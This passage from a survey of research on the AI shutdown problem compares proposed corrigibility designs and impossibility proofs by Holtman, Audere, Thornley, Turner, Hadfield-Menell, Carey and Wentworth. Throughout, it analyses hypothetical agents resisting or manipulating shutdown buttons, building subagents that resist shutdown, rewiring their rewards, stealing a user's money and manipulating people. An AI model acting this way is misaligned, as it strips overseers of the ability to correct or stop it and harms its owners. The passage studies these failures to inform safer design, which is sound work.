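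The fourth desideratum has the weakest support. Holtman expects advanced agents to want subagents that they can stop and redirect, since they can't be sure what they will need later. But an agent with this compensation plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it wants this control only to handle changes it expects in its normal work. It has no such reason to give a stop function to a machine that will be useful for as long as the normal goal lasts. Holtman also suggests making components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. Instead of full shutdown, the post-press goal could be to accept a new normal goal quickly. People could then order the agent to stop a particular subagent without having to define a safe shutdown in advance.

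### Turner's objection

In the paper's abstract, Holtman promises a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Yudkowsky said in an online discussion that he would be very surprised if the paper lived up to its abstract. Turner, who had read only the first few pages, argued that it might prove corrigibility only in a narrow sense, because it assumed a known environment and an agent whose model of the world contained an identifiable "button pressed" event. He said that nobody knows how to pick out such events reliably in a very capable agent's model, and asked how the agent would distinguish people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. He also thought that Holtman used "corrigible" for a formal property that might match the ordinary meaning only in some situations.

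Holtman replied that the agent is meant to stop on any press, whether by a person or a rock, because a system for telling them apart might fail in an emergency, and an occasional accidental stop is a smaller problem. He said that existing AI systems routinely recognise simple signals such as a stop button. He had used "corrigible" to mean the six properties, and had never offered a guarantee for every possible world. He aimed to reduce the risk, alongside other measures such as physical barriers and human oversight. He advised against building a system that redesigns its own reasoning from the ground up.

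Holtman's answer about the rock is sound, because his proofs need only a signal. But Turner's broader point still applies to agents that learn their own model of the world, since the proofs assume that the agent's reward function reads the button correctly. Holtman's paper extends the results to learning agents only if what they have learned is consistent enough, and he accepted that their prediction mistakes could weaken the layer.

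### Lobbying for other reasons

Holtman later found a gap in the six desiderata. In the second version of the paper, he describes a case from his newer work in which an agent provably satisfies all of them but may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

Suppose the agent in the factory example could campaign for a subsidy on petrol cars, and the campaign would also delay the public's decision to stop making them. Campaigning means building nine cars instead of ten, a loss of 2, but the subsidy is worth 3. The agent therefore campaigns, and would do so even if the campaign had no effect on the button. The second desideratum prohibits only a reason to prevent the press, which this agent doesn't have, yet a capable agent is still working against the people who want petrol production to stop.

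## Is there a proof that no utility function can do the job?

Each design so far has failed in its own way, so a cleverer formula might avoid all the flaws. After the 2015 paper, the physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether the same bad consequences follow from every utility function that makes an agent maximise U_N until the button is pressed and U_S afterwards, or only from the one in the paper.

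Fallenstein answered that it depends on what "maximise U_N until the press" means. Once the agent knows whether someone has pressed the button, it takes the best second action under U_S if they have and under U_N if they haven't. But it has to choose its first action before it knows. In the 2015 paper, it chooses the action with the highest E[U_N | not Press]. These two rules settle what the agent does in every situation. Many utility functions produce this behaviour, and each of them makes the agent buy the lottery ticket and build the arm.

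Any other reading describes a different agent. An agent that scores its first action by the plain average of U_N tries to prevent the press, while one that uses do(not Press) is causally indifferent. Fallenstein argues that designers can't use a theorem to decide which reading to accept.

No theorem can rule out every utility function, because U in the 2015 model can depend on everything that happens. Designers could give 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as a perfectly corrigible agent would, and 0 to all others. But to write that function, they would need to know the right action in every situation, which is what they wanted the formula to determine. An impossibility proof therefore has to assume something about the agent's preferences, and the harder that assumption is to give up, the stronger the proof.

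### Northland and Southland

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which a writer called Audere posted in 2023, concerns an agent that pursues a utility function U and should be indifferent to some event, such as a press. It sets two conditions:

- **Weak indifference**: if action A has a higher expected U than action B when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
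- **Sane pure bets**: if A and B make the event equally likely and A has the higher expected U, the agent prefers A.

Weak indifference is meant to capture the second and third desiderata, because an agent that violates it will give up some U to change the chance of the event. Sane pure bets is meant to capture the fifth.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can bet on the result but should not care who wins. It sends its bet by courier to one of the two countries. The courier is a pacifist who urges the king of the country he visits to surrender, so that country wins only 10% of the time. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

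| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions lead the agent round in a circle:

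1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance, and NS has the higher expected U. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
2. SS pays 0.1 more than NS whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher expected U. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN pays 0.1 more than SN whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers NN to SN.

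No utility function can represent these preferences, because each action would need a higher number than the one before it. Audere shows how to build a similar problem for any U that gives at least two outcomes different values.

A commenter mapped the story onto shutdown. Northland's victory stands for the agent staying on. A trip to Northland stands for behaviour that alarms the evaluators, and a trip to Southland for behaviour that reassures them. A bet on Northland stands for a long-term project, such as a factory, and a bet on Southland for work that people can interrupt without loss. If the causally indifferent agent gives both cases equal weight and uses U in each, the agents discussed so far score the four actions as follows.

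| Agent | NN | NS | SS | SN | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser of U | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Weak indifference |
| 2015 compensation | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | Sane pure bets |
| Causal indifference | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Sane pure bets |

The ordinary maximiser plans around the chance of a shutdown and gives up 0.1 in utility to do so. The agent with the 2015 compensation alarms its evaluators and starts building a factory that it has a 10% chance of finishing.

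Weak indifference can require the kind of manipulation it was supposed to exclude, because it compares averages over different sets of outcomes. Suppose there are five equally likely outcomes, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and people press the button after the two worst. The average is 1.5 with a press and 4 without one. If the agent builds an arm that also presses the button after the outcome worth 3, the averages rise to 2 and 4.5, although no outcome has improved. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to build the arm, even if doing so lowers the value of every outcome by 0.1.

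Designers can remove this fault by replacing the conditional averages with averages under do(Press) and do(not Press), but the impossibility proof still holds. If an outside force fixed the result of the war, the four actions would still have the values the table shows for each winner, so the circle would remain.

### Betting against a press

An agent that satisfies weak indifference has to accept some terrible bets. In Audere's example, U_N counts the paperclips that will exist in a year. The agent places a bet in a sealed container that nobody will open for 364 days, so the bet can't affect whether anyone presses the button. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does.

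The agent with the 2015 compensation takes the bet no matter how likely a button press is, because its score depends only on outcomes in which the button isn't pressed. If the chance of a press is 99%, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average. Including the loss in U_S would not help, because f would cancel it.

A causally indifferent agent takes the bet too if U_S rewards only shutting down, because the bet adds 1 under do(not Press) and changes nothing under do(Press). If U_S also counted paperclips, the agent would weigh a gain of 1 against a loss of 1,000,000 and refuse. But it would still accept some losing bets, because it ignores how likely a press is. For example, it would accept a bet that creates three paperclips if the button isn't pressed and destroys two if it is, since 3 − 2 > 0. With a 99% chance of a press, that bet loses 1.95 paperclips on average.

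One commenter doubted that this is a fault, and did not want an agent with a shutdown button to plan for doing well after the button is pressed. Audere replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. The reply is convincing when the agent is betting real money, because that money belongs to its owners, and anyone who knows that the owners plan to shut the agent down tonight could take the bet and win.

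Audere concludes that designers should look for agents that violate one of the two conditions in limited, predictable ways. For instance, they could cap the agent's stakes, though a capable agent implicitly bets on its own future whenever it invests in anything. If they give up weak indifference instead, the agent will sometimes sacrifice something to influence the button.

### Thornley's three theorems

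Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents, including some that don't maximise expected utility. The agents have preferences over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. An agent is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other, and has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement to X, however small, makes it prefer X to Y. If it has a preferential gap, it may still have that gap after a small improvement to X.

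The theorems draw on the following conditions. The last column gives the cost of dropping each one, mostly in Thornley's own assessment.

| Condition | Theorems | What it requires | Cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | 1, 2, 3 | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | Armstrong's compensation drops it and has the flaws of utility indifference |
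| Transitivity | 1, 2, 3 | An agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z weakly prefers X to Z | Possible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Backward Induction | 1 | The agent judges an action by predicting what it would choose or get next | The agent can't think even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | 1 | The agent doesn't mind tampering in itself | Designers must train an aversion that may be too narrow or too weak |
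| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | 1 | The agent doesn't care if probability moves between lotteries it is indifferent between | Possible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Better Chances | 1 | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X in place of Y | The agent can't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness | 2, 3 | The agent has no preferential gaps | The agent may still learn to manipulate the button |
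| Pareto Indifference | 3 | Only the utility at each step and the time of a press matter | The same as for an aversion to tampering |
| Patience | 3 | The agent gives up some utility now for enough utility later | The agent becomes less useful |

The **First Theorem** concerns a state in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and in which these actions affect only the chance of a press. If the agent meets the six conditions marked 1, it will reliably try to prevent a press whenever it prefers what it expects without one, and try to cause a press whenever it prefers what it expects with one. For example, if such an agent would rather stay on and discover ten facts than shut down after three, it will try to prevent a press even if this cuts the chance of one only from 50% to 49%.

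The **Second Theorem** shows how often an agent will have such a preference. If an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it ranks below X it also ranks below Y. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. Thornley's example is an agent that wants to discover facts and can have a short or a long trajectory, each with 0 to 5 discoveries. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Since the agent prefers more discoveries to fewer among trajectories of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

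The **Third Theorem** removes the assumption that tampering is free. Write a trajectory as a list of the utilities the agent gets at each step, ending in "shutdown" if someone presses the button, and let a, b and c stand for any stretches of such a list. The theorem concerns four trajectories, in which i and j are the utilities at an earlier and a later step and e, k and l are positive numbers:

| Name | Utilities | What happens |
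|---|---|---|
| Base | ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ | Nobody presses the button |
| Wait | ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ | The agent gives up e earlier and gains ke later |
| Rush | ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ | The agent gains e earlier and loses le later |
| Stop | ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ | Somebody presses the button before the agent gets j |

Patience means that the agent prefers Wait to Base and Base to Rush.

If the agent also meets Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity, then at least one of these is true:

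- it prefers Wait to Stop, so it would give up e to avoid a later press, or
- it prefers Stop to Rush, so it would give up e to have one.

The proof compares Base with Stop. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. If it likes Base at least as much as Stop, then by Transitivity it prefers Wait to Stop, which is the first result. If it likes Stop at least as much as Base, it prefers Stop to Rush, which is the second result.

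In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now and nothing at the next. It is also indifferent to whether it gets an extra step without discoveries before a shutdown. It will therefore give up all 50 facts to avoid being shut down before the second step. More patient agents will sacrifice more, so designers can't count on a useful agent being deterred by the resources that tampering uses up.

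Thornley considers Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation the most natural condition to give up, since designers could train an agent to dislike tampering with the button. But he doubts that they could be sure of the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, make threats or mislead people, and nobody can yet tell a general aversion from a collection of narrow ones. An aversion strong enough in training might also be outweighed by an unusually good opportunity.

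Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found, but prefers to drop it once told to. A shutdown request similarly gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. The request also becomes part of the trajectory, so an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent between honouring the request and resisting it. Thorstad adds that designers need to train a specific aversion to tampering only if the agent would otherwise ignore people's wishes, and that Thornley has not shown that it would.

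This is a good reply for an agent that has already received the request, but a weaker one for an agent that hasn't. An agent that would obey a request has a reason to stop people from making it, unless its respect for their wishes also rules that out. This is why the 2015 model includes a first action before the button press.

### Why a refusal to pay for a press leaves gaps

In his post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth reaches a conclusion close to the Second Theorem by starting from behaviour, specifically what an ideal agent would give up resources for. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the button and the agent makes 100 and 200 paperclips respectively, and let B1 be an outcome in which somebody presses it.

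The agent should spend a little to move from A1 to A2, because otherwise it is useless. It should spend nothing to move between A1 and B1 in either direction, or between A2 and B1. Each refusal to spend shows either indifference or a preferential gap. If the agent were indifferent between B1 and each of A1 and A2, it would also be indifferent between A1 and A2, but it prefers A2. So it has at least one preferential gap. An expected utility maximiser has no such gaps, because it ranks options by number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. The argument assumes transitivity, and Wentworth sets aside the option of dropping that assumption.

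The agent with the 2015 compensation seems to be a counterexample, because it maximises a utility function and gives up no U_N to change the chance of a press. It can do this because its utility for a press depends on what staying on would have brought. A press is worth 100 when staying on would have brought 100 paperclips, and 200 when it would have brought 200, so B1 has no fixed place in the ranking. This violates Thornley's Option Set Independence. If the agent can either stay on for a payoff of 1 or shut down, the two are equally good. If it also has a way to stay on for a payoff of 2, shutting down becomes better than staying on for a payoff of 1, although neither of those options has changed.

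Designers who accept gaps in the agent's preferences face a different problem. Suppose the agent is heading for A1, without a press, half the time and B1, with a press, half the time. In 20% of all cases, it could commit to causing a press where it would have got A1. In another 20%, it could commit to preventing a press where it would have got B1, so that it gets A2 instead. The chance of a press is still one half, but people no longer decide when it happens. Thornley, who was already working on agents with incomplete preferences, agreed that the wanted behaviour requires gaps and thought that designers could solve this problem.

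### Rewards that depend on what people asked for

Alexander Turner's *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* asks whether an agent that accepts every correction must violate the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem. In his example, an agent's reward depends only on whether it ends up in state A, B or C. People will send it to a state they choose unless it first disables their ability to correct it.

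Turner proved the following only for one small environment with three possible final states, and left open whether it holds generally. If the reward depends only on the final state, disabling correction is always at least as good for the agent as accepting it, because the agent can then choose any final state. It will be willing to accept every correction only if all three states have the same reward, and then it has no goal. If the reward may also depend on whether people corrected the agent, designers can make every corrected state worth more than every uncorrected one. The agent then accepts any correction, but if people don't intend to correct it, it will manipulate them into doing so.

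A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad examines, estimates how few reward functions would lead an agent to accept shutdown. If a reward function makes shutting down best in a new situation, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. Shutting down is then no longer best for a patient enough agent. If there are many such states, most reward functions favour staying on. Concluding that an agent will probably resist also requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

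Turner's example suggests letting the reward depend on what people asked for. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that this is necessary in their model. Their robot chooses whether to be on or off and how to do its task. They require that it never stays on when told to shut down, never shuts down when told to stay on, and has independent preferences about the switch and the task. Independence makes its utility the sum of a part for the switch and a part for the task. By Proposition 6, the robot meets the other two requirements for every task if and only if the part for the switch depends on the instruction.

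A bonus for following the instruction works if it is larger than any difference in value between ways of doing the task. But it has to grow with the number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, which ranks plans by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. This gives up the assumption that enough of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.

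The proof takes the instruction as given, so it doesn't cover manipulation. Suppose the task is worth 100 if people tell the robot to stay on and 0 if they tell it to shut down. The robot can obey either instruction, so its priority on obedience favors neither, and it prefers being told to stay on because the task is then worth more. This gives it a reason to influence people if it can, just like an agent with a fixed payoff for shutting down. Absolute priority for obedience could also lead to the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

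*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes a broader claim, that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutting down gives zero reward forever, some catastrophes give positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward. Suppose genuine rewards never exceed 10 per step and the rewired reward is 21. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, rewiring is worth 210 in total and leaving the reward alone is worth at most 100, so the agent rewires itself. It also refuses to shut down whenever continuing is worth more than zero.

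The result depends mostly on these premises. Setting the payoff for shutting down at zero rules out any compensation, so the result doesn't apply to utility indifference. The agent also has to value the rewired signal itself, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would judge the rewiring by how many games it won afterwards. Designers can avoid the result by dropping either premise, but choosing a better fixed number for shutdown brings back the flaws of a fixed payoff.

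*Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, seems to contradict the impossibility results because it offers a corrigible version of nearly any goal "without sacrificing performance". Its agent scores each action as if it could refuse a change of goal without penalty, and pursues that score one action at a time. In tests, agents in simple grid worlds and language models writing code accepted shutdown and still did well when nobody changed their goals.

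The claim rests on a theorem that these agents perform best among agents with corrigible goals, which is compatible with Audere's proof. An agent that scores actions as if its goal will stay the same should accept any bet, at any odds, that the goal won't change. This doesn't hurt its performance if nobody intervenes, but its owners bear the losses if somebody does.

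## Do designs built on something other than a compensating payment avoid the same flaws?

Some researchers have looked for a reason other than a compensating payment for an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button. The agent might treat a press as information about its goal, have no preference about when it is shut down, consist of two planners that bet on whether the button will be pressed, aim to be shut down, or rank obedience above its task. The flaws found in the 2015 design suggest asking whether each agent has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed, whether it keeps the shutdown mechanism working, and whether the machines it builds will stop when people tell them to.

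### An agent that is unsure of its goal

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what the person wants. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

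Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a person who makes no mistakes allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore prefers waiting to either acting at once or switching itself off.

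The extra 4 comes from what the robot learns from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the person decided by tossing a coin, the robot would learn nothing from the decision, and waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1. The robot would therefore protect its switch from lightning, whereas Holtman's agent stops even if a rock falls on the button.

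Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q

This equals 2 when q = 0.4, so the robot bypasses anyone who errs more often than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think some robots should do this, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

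The more confident the robot is, the lower the human error rate at which it stops deferring. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10q, where q is the person's error rate, so it stops deferring once q reaches 0.01. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be. A robot that is certain the action is good defers only to someone who never errs. This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, but people want a shutdown button in case it isn't.

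While the robot is unsure, it does well on all three questions. A working switch is worth 4 units of utility to it, so it would give up anything less than that to repair a broken one, whereas the indifferent agent would not give up 0.01 to test its pump. The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to put a stop routine in its crane software and to warn people about an overheating reactor, since a well-informed decision is worth more to it than an ignorant one. It also has a reason not to deceive a reliable person, because doing so would destroy information it can use. These motives weaken as it becomes more certain.

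### When the goal itself contains a mistake

The result also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey examines what happens when this assumption fails, using games related to those about avoiding the button.

The person is equally likely to have either of two sets of preferences. A risky action is worth 2 to them under the first set and −50 under the second, while a safe action is worth 1 under both. The person recommends an action, and a working robot infers the preferences from the recommendation. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error. The faulty robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends.

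With good recommendations, the person gets an average of 1.5 from a working robot and −24 from a faulty one. The overall average is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 24 = −1.05, so the person would be better off without the robot.

Letting the person order a shutdown before the risky action takes effect does not help. The faulty robot treats the order as evidence about which set of preferences the person has, but it expects to gain by continuing under either set. No instruction can make it stop, because it assigns no probability to its reward function being wrong.

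Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. This raises the person's average payoff to 0.9, as long as the robot can't gain by avoiding the button. Replacing the hard-coding with a large reward for shutting down doesn't work, because the working robot then shuts down too, and the person gets nothing from either robot.

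Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain robots are no substitute for a working shutdown button. They would apply only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey would prefer a system whose obedience depended on one small, verified module rather than on the whole reward function and all the robot's prior beliefs.

Thorstad is more optimistic about learning from shutdown requests, particularly if people can say how worried they are. Suppose an agent expects its plan to be worth 10 but allows a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. If people are 50 times as likely to make an urgent request when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, such a request raises that chance to almost 5%. The plan is then worth about −38, so the agent has good reason to stop. But as Carey's faulty robot shows, an agent that gives the catastrophe no probability at all will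 ignore any request, however urgent.

### Having no preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley's theorems do not apply to agents with incomplete preferences, so *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. The length of a trajectory is the time until the agent receives its shutdown signal. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad either is.

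Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. Thornley argues that an agent can have a preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, because a competent agent never regards any length of time before shutdown as impossible. Both options therefore give some probability to an early shutdown and some to a late one, so the agent need not decide at random whether to resist, as the definition might suggest.

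The argument then runs as follows.

1. POST, together with three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, implies that the agent has preferences only between gambles that cover the same set of lengths.
2. A competent agent that has no preference between several prizes will not pay to change their odds. If you like every flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.
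3. The agent therefore won't pay to move probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

In one example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance of a late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
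| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately at each length, finds that allowing it yields one more paperclip in both cases, and so allows it.

Neutrality doesn't determine the choice when one action is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. By adding a few more conditions, Thornley derives Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length of its run and ignores how likely each length is. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can adjust the scale for each length to make the agent act as if an early shutdown had any probability they choose, as long as the agent can't change that probability,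 and the agent's beliefs can stay accurate.

### What Neutrality+ leaves open

Like the fixed-weight design that failed in the asteroid example, Neutrality+ is a weighted sum of conditional averages, with one average for each possible shutdown time. It therefore lets the agent manage the news, as Thornley acknowledges.

In his example, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and a coin decides whether a third step would earn $0 or $3. If the coin lands on the $3 side, people will probably shut the agent down before the third step, so there is a 50% chance of a third step that earns nothing, a 40% chance of a shutdown before it, and a 10% chance of a third step that earns $3. The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only if the coin lands on the $3 side, which swaps the 40% and 10% chances. Average earnings if shutdown comes before the third step are $2 with or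 without the robot. If shutdown comes after it, the robot raises the average from (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50 to (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 ≈ $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot, and would give up at most 41 cents in the first step to do so.

Thornley expects this to cause little trouble. Like the indifferent agent, this one has to commit itself before it gets the news, and people can make such commitments expensive. The agent also won't pay to hide them. It would build the robot openly to save 50 cents, even if that raised the chance of an immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. If the cheapest method happens to be secret, Thornley thinks the agent will probably commit to shutting itself down after all but the very best news, which he considers fairly benign.

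The last of these replies is weak because it also holds for Fallenstein's lottery ticket. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to an early and a late shutdown, and can reliably commit to shutting down early unless the ticket wins. Buying the ticket scores 0 for early shutdown and 1,000,000 for late shutdown, while keeping the cash scores 1,000 for each. The agent therefore buys the ticket. If the ticket loses, the agent shuts down without resisting, but it has already spent its owner's money.

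The agent's resistance to shutdown can also depend on what it would learn by surviving. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that if it resisted and was still running at the second step, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a token effort. In his example, that effort raises its chance of avoiding an early shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

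Thornley claims that a neutral agent handles maintenance better than Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, because it plans for shutdown and they do not. Whether this protects the cooling pump depends on what the agent values. If its preferences between trajectories of the same length cover what happens after the signal, it would lose 1,000,000 in the early-shutdown case by skipping the pump test, so it tests the pump. If it counts only what it produces before the signal, it skips the test to save the 0.01.

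The corroded wire is a harder case because mending it would make an early shutdown more likely. Neutrality rules out giving anything up to do that, just as it rules out giving anything up to cut the wire. The agent will still protect itself from other dangers, because only the signal counts as shutdown. For instance, a neutral robot will wait for a gap in traffic if being run over would end its work.

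A neutral agent can also block its shutdown button by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

On subagents, Thornley points out that an agent's easiest way to get help is to copy itself, and that exact copies will be neutral too. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would have to train one and face an alignment problem of its own. People could watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. This is a reasonable answer for helpers as complex as the agent, but the crane software is an ordinary program that needn't be a copy of the agent. Unless the neutral agent's preferences cover what the cranes do after the signal, it saves 0.2 by leaving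 out the stop routine, as the indifferent agent does.

### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests the proposal's training method on more capable systems than earlier work did. The agent faces the same situation many times, can't remember its earlier choices, and gets less reward for a length it has already chosen often. With two lengths and the settings in these experiments, the reward in the second round is multiplied by about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and by about 1.05 if it switches. The best policy is to choose each length half the time and do as well as possible within it.

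The agents collected coins in small grid worlds. In one, they could reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delayed shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. In 200 worlds not seen in training, two versions scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing the shorter and longer run equally often. A 79–21 split would score about 0.75. They collected 74% and 75% of the coins available for the run length they chose, beating agents trained with an ordinary reward by 11% and 18%. A language model trained on written descriptions of such worlds scored 0.96 for neutrality and took the best coin every time.

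These results show that the training carries over to new puzzles of the same kind. The language model chose from five listed answers, and no agent had the chance to deceive a person, maintain a shutdown mechanism or build a machine. The experiments therefore test only the first step of Thornley's argument, that people can train agents to satisfy POST. The later steps rely on the proofs.

Thorstad objects that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax". In the example above, the neutral agent collects 3 on average and an ordinary one collects 4. If the distant coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would collect 501 and the ordinary one 1,000. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they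 don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail.

Thornley considers a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car. The driver reasons badly because they would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it doesn't make the same mistake. This defends the agent's consistency, but its owner does have such a preference and bears the loss.

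Thornley gives an example of how large that loss can be. An agent managing a user's money can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, there is a 99% chance that people will shut it down before it earns another $100. If it works legally, the chance is 1%. The user's expected gain is $100 from the legal work and $3 from the theft. The neutral agent steals, because it ends up $1 ahead whenever it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. This makes POST the only thing they have to get right the first time, provided they can recover from the mistakes they learn from.

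### Two planners that bet on the button

In 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell proposed another use of the do-operation. Their agent contains two planners. One maximises U_N on the supposition do(not Press), and the other maximises U_S on the supposition do(Press). The planners can make binding deals, and each can veto any action. After a veto, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

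Each planner is certain that the button will end up in the state it assumes, so both accept a deal that gives full control to whichever of them was right once the button's state is known. The agent then follows U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, with no compensation term.

An action must first be at least as good for both planners as the default of doing nothing. Suppose the construction agent considers leaving the stop routine out of its crane software. The first planner would gain 0.2, but the second would lose 10,000 and veto the plan. Multiplying U_S by ten would not change the veto, whereas causal indifference depends on the scale of U_S. Each planner expects the button reading to favour it, so both want the reading to be accurate and would agree to mend a corroded wire.

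Neither planner has a reason to influence the press, because each plans as if its actions can't affect the button. But like the causally indifferent agent, this one can manipulate people for other reasons. If U_N rewards a chatbot for flattery and U_S doesn't penalize it, neither planner vetoes the flattery. Wentworth and Lorell also concede that the agent would not particularly care if one of its actions killed its operators as a side effect.

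The default action, doing nothing, causes the most difficulty. If U_S rewards only a safe shutdown, doing nothing is already ideal for the second planner. It would veto a building worth 500 to the first planner if construction made a safe shutdown even slightly less likely. To get any work done, the designers need a U_S that rates some useful plan above doing nothing without also rewarding something dangerous.

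Bargaining between the planners is another weakness. A planner might threaten to veto everything unless it gets a better deal. It might also try to disable the other planner before the button's state is known, so that the other can't veto its plans. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two can negotiate and keep their agreements, and leave enforcement to later work.

### Agents that want to be off

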